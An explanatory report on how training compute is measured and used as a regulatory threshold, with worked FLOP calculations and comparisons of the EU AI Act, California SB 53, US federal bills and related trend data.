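# Using training compute in AI policy, and what the trend data can support

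## What training compute is and why policy uses it

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one multiplication or addition. In the past few years, policymakers have used it to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties for models above 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, imposed duties for models above 10^26 FLOP. "Compute" can also mean the hardware, so a "compute policy" may concern a finished model, a data center or a shipment of chips.

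### FLOP, FLOP/s and the size of a training run

FLOP and FLOP/s look alike and measure different things. FLOP is a total. FLOP/s, or operations per second, is the speed of a chip or of a cluster, a group of chips wired together to work as one system. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s is then the car's speed. Getting from one to the other takes a multiplication:

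training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds of training × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so large runs typically reach only 30 to 50%, according to *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI. Epoch AI is a nonprofit institute whose public database supplies most of the figures in this field.

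The numbers are too large to mean much by themselves, and each step in the exponent is a factor of ten. It helps to convert them into chips, days and money. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, priced a training run on the H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia that now serves as the common yardstick. They assumed 990 trillion FLOP/s per chip, 30% utilisation and a rent of $5.60 per chip-hour. On those assumptions:

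| Training compute | H100s needed to finish in 39 days | Rent | A model near this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 100 | about $0.5 million | AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures (somewhat below) |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | about $52 million | GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | about $520 million | Grok-3 (somewhat above) |

Sastry and colleagues write that 10^26 operations would cost "no less than $100 million". In a footnote, they calculate that sum for GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 operations, so 10^26 would cost about five times as much at the same rates. Chips have since become cheaper per operation. In February 2024, when they wrote, no publicly known model had passed 10^26 operations. The first in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which xAI released a year later.

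### How developers make a model

In pre-training, the first stage, the model processes a very large body of data, mostly text for a language model, and predicts each fragment from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, to reduce the error. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples or apply reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rates the model's attempts at a task and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Running the finished model for users is called inference.

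For years pre-training used far more compute than the later stages of training, and Sastry and colleagues wrote that later enhancement "typically requires much less compute". That has become less safe to assume. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that post-training began as a small share of the total and gave large gains, so laboratories used their limited chips to expand it. As a result, GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 despite using less training compute overall. Epoch expected this to be temporary, because once post-training is a large share of the total, tripling it nearly triples the total. The 2026 International AI Safety Report likewise finds that improvements come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

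Inference takes very little compute per answer, but a popular model answers hundreds of millions of people, and Amazon's cloud business once estimated that inference made up 90% of its workload. Developers also use extra inference compute to get better answers, by letting a model reason at length or make many attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this practice as widespread. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that companies now face a three-way trade-off between pre-training, post-training and inference. A training compute total covers at most the first two. No agreed standard defines what it should include, and most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run.

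### What scaling laws say

Developers spend this much because the return has been unusually regular. A scaling law is a curve fitted to many training runs that relates a model's prediction error, called loss, to the resources behind it. When compute, data and the number of parameters grow together, loss falls smoothly along a power law, roughly

loss ≈ a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results. If b were 0.05, for illustration, ten times the compute would cut the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times by about 21%. Each further improvement of the same proportion costs another multiplication, which is why the totals run to such exponents.

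The curve holds for a given architecture and training method, and a better method achieves lower loss with the same compute. It also assumes that the compute budget is split sensibly between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known early version in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues found differently shaped laws in 2022, though both found strong returns to scale. Loss is a technical score, and lower loss goes with greater ability at real tasks. But that ability improves unevenly across tasks and sometimes abruptly, so a smooth loss curve does not imply smooth progress in any particular skill, including dangerous ones.

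### The case for governing through hardware

Compute's importance to AI does not by itself show that a government could act on it. The standard argument that it could comes from Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and various universities and institutes. They compare computing hardware with the other ingredients of a model (data, algorithms and skilled people) and with the finished model.

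Hardware is detectable because a frontier cluster holds tens of thousands of chips and draws tens of megawatts. One Amazon system of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, by the paper's estimate. In 2023 there were only around 140 data centres worldwide above 100 megawatts, the class of site that trained GPT-4. Hardware is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. A chip can't do a second job while it is busy with the first, whereas anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

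Officials can also quantify hardware by counting chips and reading their speed and memory from a specification sheet. A cluster's capacity is different from the compute used to train a model, though policy debates often conflate the two. The capacity can put an upper limit on the training compute. The 2023 executive order covered clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. At 30 to 50% utilisation, a cluster at that threshold needs between 23 and 39 days to perform 10^26 operations.

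Finally, a handful of companies make the hardware. The Dutch firm ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. The Nvidia figure is the most dated of these, because large cloud companies now design their own chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. Having more designers does not weaken the argument much as long as manufacturing stays concentrated.

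Sastry and colleagues summarise the comparison in a set of ratings, which rest on their own judgement:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

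The last column gives much of the reason for acting during training. Governments regulate most products when they are sold or used. But a trained model needs only a small amount of hardware to run, and once it has been stolen or published, no authority can find every copy. During training, the activity is still large and visible.

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" describes three uses of compute in AI policy: visibility, allocation and enforcement. For visibility, cloud providers and developers could report large training jobs, and a registry could record who owns advanced chips. Allocation means steering compute towards some users and away from others, which governments already do through subsidised research computers and export controls. Enforcement is the most speculative use. It includes chips that refuse to run a large job unless several parties give cryptographic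 consent, modelled on the locks on nuclear weapons. The paper's authors disagree about which of these mechanisms would be desirable, and they call many of them sketches.

The paper also acknowledges the risks of governing compute. Monitoring may expose private data or trade secrets, and a regulator that holds every laboratory's figures becomes a target for spies. Central control over compute concentrates power and gives the regulated firms a reason to try to capture the regulator. Buyers shut out by export controls have tried smuggling chips and renting them abroad, and in the longer run they have reason to build their own supply chain. The paper also concedes that its focus on deep learning, an unusually compute-hungry branch of AI, biases its analysis towards finding compute important. It proposes exempting consumer hardware, reserving compute controls for harms too large to compensate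 afterwards, and reviewing every threshold at least once a year.

Other objections concern how well training compute tracks risk. AlphaFold 2 surpassed human performance at predicting protein structures with under 10^23 operations, around a hundredth of GPT-4's total, so a narrow model with dangerous abilities could fall well below any threshold set for general models. Sastry and colleagues therefore call compute a good high-level proxy for risk in general-purpose frontier models, but not necessarily for narrow abilities. Removing a trained model's safeguards can also take little compute. Researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters), with a single chip and $200. Better algorithms and cheaper chips also keep lowering the compute and money needed to reach any given level of ability, even as the cost of the best models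 rises. On this view, a compute rule delays the spread of a dangerous capability and gives society time to prepare, but does not prevent it permanently.

That claim is more modest than the paper's own comparison with uranium might suggest. Chips and enriched uranium are both hard to make and possible to track. But a published bomb design has seldom been enough to produce a bomb, whereas people who have a model's published parameters can skip the expensive training.

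### Three kinds of trend data

Arguments about compute policy lean on three series of measurements, and a figure from one cannot stand in for a figure from another.

The series on training runs records how much computation went into individual models and how fast that amount is growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, or around 10,000-fold in total. A compute threshold for models applies to the quantity measured in this series, and many of the series' entries are estimates by people outside the developers.

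Policymakers can use a second series, on chips and data centres, to see how much computing capacity exists, where it is and who controls it. Epoch builds it from company accounts, customs records and similar evidence, and converts different chips into "H100 equivalents". *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, January 2026) reports that the world total has passed 15 million. About 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used in training runs is growing about fivefold. Over three years these rates compound to about 16-fold and 125-fold, so extrapolating training runs from chip sales, or the reverse, gives badly wrong estimates.

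Capacity is also weak evidence of use. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has computing power equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. At 30% utilisation, it could perform 10^26 operations in under three days if its owner used the whole site for one training run. The hardware series shows that such a run is possible, but not whether anyone has done one, since the owner may be using the same chips to answer users' questions.

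Algorithmic efficiency, the third series, tracks how much compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. In AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), a podcast interview, Epoch's director Jaime Sevilla estimated that this amount falls roughly threefold a year for language models. Researchers can't measure the trend directly, so they infer it by comparing models, and it is the least certain of the three. It matters for fixed thresholds because, at that pace, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 10^25 in two years.

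### Four things a policy may ask of the data

Policies use training compute figures in four ways, and the figures are not equally reliable for each. A developer that must report its own training run needs a count, which can be nearly exact if the law specifies what to include and the developer's logs record it. A regulator monitoring a secretive or foreign laboratory needs an estimate based on chips, dates and test scores, which may be off by a factor of three, or of thirty. A legislature that wants its threshold to last five years needs a forecast of how large training runs will become, which adds the risk that the trend breaks. A rule that imposes safety duties above a threshold relies on a prediction that models above it are likelier to cause serious harm than models below it, but harm also depends on what people, or the model itself, will do after training. The same figure, such as 10^26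 FLOP, can be used in all four ways, so anyone who designs or judges a compute policy has to ask which use the policy depends on and whether the data are good enough for it.

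## Deciding what a compute figure should trigger

A legislature that sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to define which models its rule covers must still decide what the rule does. Crossing the threshold might oblige the developer to notify the government, or to test the model and publish the results. It might create a legal presumption that the model is dangerous, which the developer can try to rebut. The strictest rules might require a licence or forbid the training altogether. This choice comes before questions of measurement because it determines how serious an error in the figure would be.

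### What errors cost under each duty

A compute threshold can produce false positives, which are harmless models above the line, and false negatives, which are dangerous models below it. Some of these errors come from bad measurement, as when a developer undercounts its operations, and better counting can remove them. Others would remain even if the count were exact, because models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in how dangerous they are.

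Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers release 100 general-purpose models in a year and that five of them could do serious harm. A threshold catches 20 models, including four of the five, which makes 16 false positives and one false negative. A duty on all 20 is then worth imposing if the harm it prevents per dangerous model exceeds four times its cost per harmless model. In general, where p is the share of caught models that are dangerous, the condition is

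harm prevented per dangerous model > cost per harmless model × (1 − p) / p

At p = 20% the multiplier is 4, and at p = 1% it is 99. Nobody knows p for the thresholds now in force. A light duty passes this test across a wide range of guesses for p, but a burdensome one passes only if p is high or the harm is enormous.

Notification is the least burdensome duty. The developer tells an agency that it is training a large model, and perhaps how it protects the model from theft. If the model is harmless, this wastes some staff time, which is minor next to a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars or more. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the agency loses its early warning, though every other law still applies. The developer's own forecast before the run starts is accurate enough for this purpose, and the legislature can set the threshold low to allow for error. Undercounting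 can still delay notification. If the compute a laboratory uses per run grows fivefold a year, as it has for the largest runs, undercounting by a factor of three gives the laboratory about eight extra months before it has to report.

A duty to test a model and publish the results requires specialist staff and often outside evaluators, and publication can expose trade secrets. If the threshold misses a dangerous model, that model may reach users before anyone has checked it for the dangerous ability. The developer and regulator must agree before release on whether the duty applies, so a factor-of-two dispute over the compute figure matters, but only for models close to the threshold. Test results also give the legislature its first evidence about p, because after a year it would know roughly how many of the 20 models were dangerous, as far as the tests can detect danger.

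Under a rebuttable presumption, the law treats a model above the compute threshold as dangerous until the developer shows otherwise. The developer of a harmless model has to pay to assemble its case, and carries the full duties if the case fails. Such cases are hard to make because tests can miss dangerous abilities. The presumption also doesn't cover dangerous models below the threshold, so the regulator needs a separate power to designate those. If officials can both accept rebuttals and designate models, they can correct the threshold's mistakes one model at a time, and the threshold only has to classify most models correctly.

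A licensing rule bars a developer from training or releasing a model until an authority agrees. This delays harmless models above the compute threshold, and at the current rate the largest runs elsewhere will more than double in size during a six-month wait. A dangerous model below the threshold can still be legally released without review. If the licence covers training, the authority has to rely on the developer's planned compute, because the run hasn't happened yet. Firms will also size their runs to finish just under the threshold, so developers and the authority need a counting method that gives them the same answer. Compute is a sensible basis for deciding who has to apply, but a poor one for granting or refusing a licence, because it doesn't measure the safeguards on a particular model.

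Under a ban on training above a compute threshold, whether a model may be trained depends only on its compute figure. A false positive blocks a useful model, and because the model is never trained, nobody can test it and discover the mistake. A ban also makes false negatives more likely, because it gives developers a strong reason to get more capability out of the compute they may still use. The compute count would have to be nearly exact, and inspectors would have to be able to check it in every country with large clusters.

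Some people accept these costs. *Taking Control* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, proposes a global cap on training compute to reduce the risk of human extinction. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites it among works that support a threshold. If the harm is extinction, the condition above can hold even when p is tiny. The dispute is then about how plausible extinction is and whether a cap would prevent it, and better compute data would not settle either question.

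### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the best-known case for using compute at the least burdensome end of this range. They argue that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying which general-purpose models deserve regulators' attention. It correlates with capability and risk, developers can quantify it, and outsiders can verify it. It is also available earlier than the results of tests for dangerous abilities, which can't be run until there is a model to test. Developers have to plan the size of a run to book the chips, so they know the approximate figure before training ends and usually before it starts.

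"Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation" compares compute with alternatives including direct estimates of risk, capability evaluations, counts of parameters or data, and "effective compute", which adjusts the raw figure for better algorithms. It finds raw compute considerably more suitable than any of these for the first sorting of models. But because compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, the paper's main recommendation is that a compute figure should not by itself determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. The figure should trigger notification and then closer scrutiny, such as evaluations and risk assessments, whose results can inform the choice of safeguards.

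In the invented example, all 20 developers would notify the regulator and test their models. If the tests worked, only the four dangerous models would need costly safeguards, and the other 16 developers would pay only for a test. Doctors similarly use a cheap screening test before an expensive diagnosis, and in both systems nobody examines the cases that the first stage passes over. Here, the fifth dangerous model would go untested. Many false positives are therefore acceptable in a filter, but few false negatives are, which is a reason to set the compute threshold lower for a filter than for a ban.

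The argument is strongest if dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models. It is weaker for narrow scientific models such as AlphaFold 2 and for small models trained on the outputs of larger ones. In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that this may require further legislation.

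Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, reach much the same conclusion. In *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, Matteo Pistillo, Suzanne Van Arsdale and their co-authors recommend treating a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with a mechanism for updating it. The agreement is not independent, since Lennart Heim co-wrote both works and the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues. The lawyers add that a threshold limits the duties to firms that can spend millions of dollars on a single model, which spares universities and individual researchers.

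Compute can also matter in law without a threshold. Under tort law, a developer's liability may depend on whether it could have foreseen the harm, and a court might treat a very large training run as a sign that it could. Officials might use compute as a proxy when they assess a threat to national security, or weigh it when they estimate the effects of a new regulation. Errors in the figure do less damage in these settings because a judge can consider the figure alongside other evidence. But a large run would be weak evidence of foreseeability, because it only makes general ability likely, and a plaintiff has to show that the developer could foresee a particular kind of harm.

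A compute threshold also makes a legal definition easier to apply, because a developer can check its own training run against a number without first deciding whether its model is dangerous. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that the 2023 US executive order contained two complementary definitions of the models it covered. One described a model in words, including high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, and the other used a threshold of 10^26 operations. The Institute for Law & AI also describes combining the two approaches, with Congress writing a general definition into the statute and an agency issuing a more technical one that it can update.

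### What the existing rules attach to the line

Most instruments that governments have adopted or proposed set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union sets it at 10^25. They differ more in what crossing the threshold triggers and in the other conditions they add.

| Instrument | Compute threshold | Extra criteria | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission can also designate models below the line | Notification and a rebuttable presumption, leading to testing, risk mitigation, incident reports and security | In application since August 2025 |
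| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the government on training, security and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Transparency report and incident reports; for large firms, also a published safety framework and risk assessments | Law since September 2025 |
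| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same revenue figure | Safety transparency and incident reports, with heavier duties for large firms | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same revenue figure | Safety transparency, with heavier duties for large firms | Passed the legislature in 2026 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (US Senate) | 10^26 | None | Compulsory federal evaluation; no deployment without taking part | Introduced September 2025 |
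| FRONTIER Act (US House) | 10^26 | Two higher tiers, by revenue and AI spending | Transparency and incident reports; audits and outside assessment in the higher tiers | Introduced July 2026; under revision |
| Senate negotiators' draft | None reported | "Most advanced capabilities" | Duty to design against catastrophic risks | Under negotiation in September 2026 |

The EU's rule is the clearest example of a rebuttable presumption. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which places it in the class of models with systemic risk. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but the model stays in the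 class if the Commission finds the argument insufficient. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users. The Act can therefore correct the threshold when it wrongly includes or misses a model, but officials have to judge each such model individually.

Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties add to those that Article 53 imposes for general-purpose models of any size, such as providing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Compute thus determines whether a provider must reduce risks at all, but how far it must go depends on the risks it finds. This is close to what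 Heim and Koessler recommend, and they judged the EU and US rules of 2024 largely consistent with their recommendation.

Crossing a compute threshold triggers less in California. The California Legislature defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or has started to. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases such a model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions, but it doesn't have to cover safety tests. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes injury, within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

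The duties about catastrophic risk apply only to a developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing its models, and summarise the results at each release. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of the models. California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer chooses its own tests and limits, so the law requires it to have and disclose a safety policy, but not to meet a set standard.

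Revenue measures a firm's ability to bear these costs, not the danger of its model. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could rent chips for a training run above 10^26 operations and owe only the short report. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, used a cost test instead. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that the bill's first version used 10^26 operations alone, and that the version the legislature passed also required the compute to cost more than $100 million. The cost of compute rises with the size of the run, whereas a revenue test can exclude a large run because the firm that paid for it has little revenue.

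Utah's HB 286 combined the same 10^26 and $500 million figures. It failed in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### Where Congress stands

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. The most developed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It grew out of their broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July and referred to two committees, with no later action by early September.

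Like California, the bill covers general-purpose models above 10^26 operations and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count. It then sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency report at release; incident reports within 72 hours |
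| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly independent audit, registration |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a federally licensed verification body |

The spending test covers a laboratory that has modest sales but trains on a very large scale, which California's revenue test can miss. But a developer must meet both conditions to enter a higher tier, so one that spends billions before it sells anything stays in the lowest tier. A developer in the large tier may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current registration. The registration resembles a licence, but the developer obtains it by filing information about its ownership and contacts and paying a fee, and does not have to show that the model is safe.

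The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a frontier model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan states that a final order requires a written finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, expires after 90 days, and can be challenged in court. The 10^26 figure determines which models the power covers, but the Secretary needs evidence about a particular model to suspend it. An undercount is therefore much more serious than an overcount, because it could put a dangerous model beyond the emergency power, whereas after an overcount the Secretary would still have to prove the danger.

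The July version is the latest whose full text the sponsors have released. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a rewrite that would let stricter state laws stand, whereas the July bill would have blocked new state duties in the same areas. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the text was still unreleased and gave the bill's threshold as 10^26. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits where AI systems help build new models. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. The bill lapses in January 2027 when the new Congress begins, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

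The Senate talks have produced no public threshold. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported on 11 September that the draft would impose a "duty of care", requiring companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Negotiators also wanted the government to have the power to block a release, subject to the federal courts. The draft would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities", and the report includes no compute figure. Four days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable care and send in auditors. President Trump had suggested he would not sign a bill setting new rules for AI.

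A capability test is closer to what legislators care about, but it leaves developers unsure whether the law covers them until someone has tested their models. The Senate could avoid that by using a compute figure to decide whose models must be tested and the test results to decide who owes the duty of care.

### One model under two sets of rules

Suppose a firm trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The firm had $600 million in revenue last year, has no larger model, and plans to offer this one in both the EU and California.

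The model's training compute is three times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The firm must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will pass that threshold, which may be before training begins. It can try to rebut the presumption, but a general chatbot of this size would have few exceptional features to support its case. Unless the firm succeeds, it must meet the Article 55 duties (evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and security) as well as the documentation duties of Article 53. These duties apply regardless of the firm's revenue.

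Under California law, the model has 30% of the compute needed to count as a frontier model. The firm is therefore not a frontier developer, so the $500 million test for frontier developers does not apply. SB 53 requires no transparency report, safety framework or incident report for this model. The California Legislature also encourages voluntary reports of critical incidents involving models below the compute threshold, but only from frontier developers, which excludes this firm.

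| Question | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Is 3 × 10^25 above the line? | Yes, by a factor of 3 | No, short by a factor of 3.3 |
| Does $600 million in revenue matter? | No | Only if the firm trains a larger model |
| Must the firm notify anyone of the model? | Yes, the Commission | No |
| Must it test the model and reduce the risks? | Yes, unless its rebuttal succeeds | No |

The tenfold gap between the two thresholds is about 17 months of growth at the pace of the largest training runs. If this firm's next model used five times as much compute, it would reach 1.5 × 10^26 and put the firm directly in California's heavier tier. If the firm's revenue were $450 million, it would need only the short transparency report and incident reports for the same model.

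An error in the count could have the same effect. If the firm had undercounted by a factor of 3.5, the true figure would be 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, and all of the Californian duties would apply instead of none. Later training can also take the model over the threshold, because SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run. Slightly more than 7 × 10^25 FLOP of further training would be enough.

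## Counting the compute of a training run

A developer can count a model's training compute by two methods, because it knows the model's design, how much data the model processed and how long each chip ran. The architecture method multiplies the number of operations the model needs for each piece of data by the amount of data, while the hardware method starts from the speed and running time of the chips. The arithmetic is easy in both. Most disagreements are about conventions, such as what counts as one operation, and about which of the developer's computations count toward the model's total.

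### The architecture method

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the chip multiplies nearly every parameter by an input value and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter in the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction.

Training also needs a backward pass, in which the chip works out how to reduce the error. It calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed, so that the training algorithm can adjust the parameters. It also calculates how the error would change if the inputs to each layer of the model changed, because the layer before needs that result for its own adjustment. Each calculation takes another multiplication and addition per parameter, so the backward pass costs four operations, twice as many as the forward pass. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in *Estimating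 training compute of Deep Learning models*, find that the ratio is often close to 2:1 for neural networks in general. Adding the two passes gives six:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B is the largest model in a family that Meta released with open weights. The usual inputs are 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

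Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* attributes the same figure to RTR, the Austrian regulator. The total is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's.

A training run's token count includes repeated passes over the same data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model trained for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, which makes about 10 trillion training tokens.

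The word "active" matters for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks and leaves the rest idle. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the count is

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

With all 671 billion parameters, the same formula would give 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high. The Commission's version uses the total number of parameters, but the Commission offers it only for some "dense" models, in which every parameter is active. Applying it to DeepSeek-V3 by mistake would raise the estimate from a third of the EU threshold to six times the threshold.

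The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in its context, the stretch of text that the model processes at once. According to the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, the ratio of this work to the rest is roughly the context length divided by 12 times the model's width, where width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. For a width of 16,000, the omitted work is about 4% of the rest at a context of 8,000 tokens and 67% at 128,000. Developers usually do most of their pre-training on short contexts, so the error for a whole run tends to be small. A footnote in the Commission's guidelines cites the same paper but compares the context length with the number of parameters instead of the width. Any model with a billion parameters would pass that test at any context length now in use, so passing it doesn't show that the omitted work is small.

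### The hardware method

The Commission's hardware method uses the usual formula, which multiplies the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the peak FLOP/s of each chip and the utilisation. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. An H100 has a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s (989 trillion operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic. It can therefore perform at most 3.56 × 10^18 operations in an hour (*FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, 2026).

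DeepSeek's figure for V3 is 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. If the H800 has the same peak speed, those hours allow at most

(2.788 × 10^6) × (3.56 × 10^18) ≈ 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP

The architecture method gave 3.3 × 10^24, so the implied utilisation is 33%. That is within the normal range for large runs. The chip-hours also cover short later stages of training that the token count omits, which slightly lowers this utilisation figure.

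This check can catch some errors, since an implied utilisation of 5% or 90% would have shown that one of the inputs was wrong. But all the inputs come from DeepSeek, and the check would not detect a run that the company left out of both the hours and the tokens.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, describes an even simpler version in its 2024 *Issue Brief* on how developers should measure training compute. In its hardware method, a developer multiplies chip-days by peak speed and ignores utilisation, which gives a ceiling on the true total. If that ceiling is below the threshold, the run needs no finer count. DeepSeek-V3's ceiling, 9.9 × 10^24, is just below the EU threshold. For runs that need more precision, the Forum often prefers the architecture method.

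A developer that estimates training compute from logs of how busy its chips were can overcount by up to a third if it doesn't subtract recomputation. Recomputation saves memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and calculating them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the count from six operations per parameter and token to eight. Both the Commission and the Forum exclude the repeated work because it adds nothing to the finished model.

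### Number formats and other conventions

Chips work faster on less precise numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8-bit arithmetic. At the 8-bit peak, the same chip-hours allow about 2 × 10^25 operations. The architecture method still gives 3.3 × 10^24, so the implied utilisation falls to 17%. A utilisation figure should be used only with the peak speed that the developer used to calculate it. An analyst who combined the 8-bit peak with the 33% utilisation, which is based on the 16-bit peak, would get 6.6 × 10^24, double the right answer. With the 8-bit peak, the ceiling test also can't show that the run stayed below the EU threshold, because 2 × 10^25 is above it.

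A law also has to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. The Commission and the Forum both count all operations equally. The Forum reasons that a model's capabilities depend more on the number of operations than on their precision. A legislature could instead weight each operation by its number of bits, which would better reflect the hardware work and could lower DeepSeek-V3's total to as little as 1.6 × 10^24. Equal counting is easier to apply, but it lets a developer who switches to 8-bit arithmetic reach a threshold in about half the chip time. Either convention would work if the law specified it. The California Legislature avoided a related dispute by writing "integer or floating-point operations" into SB 53, so a developer can't escape the count by training with whole numbers.

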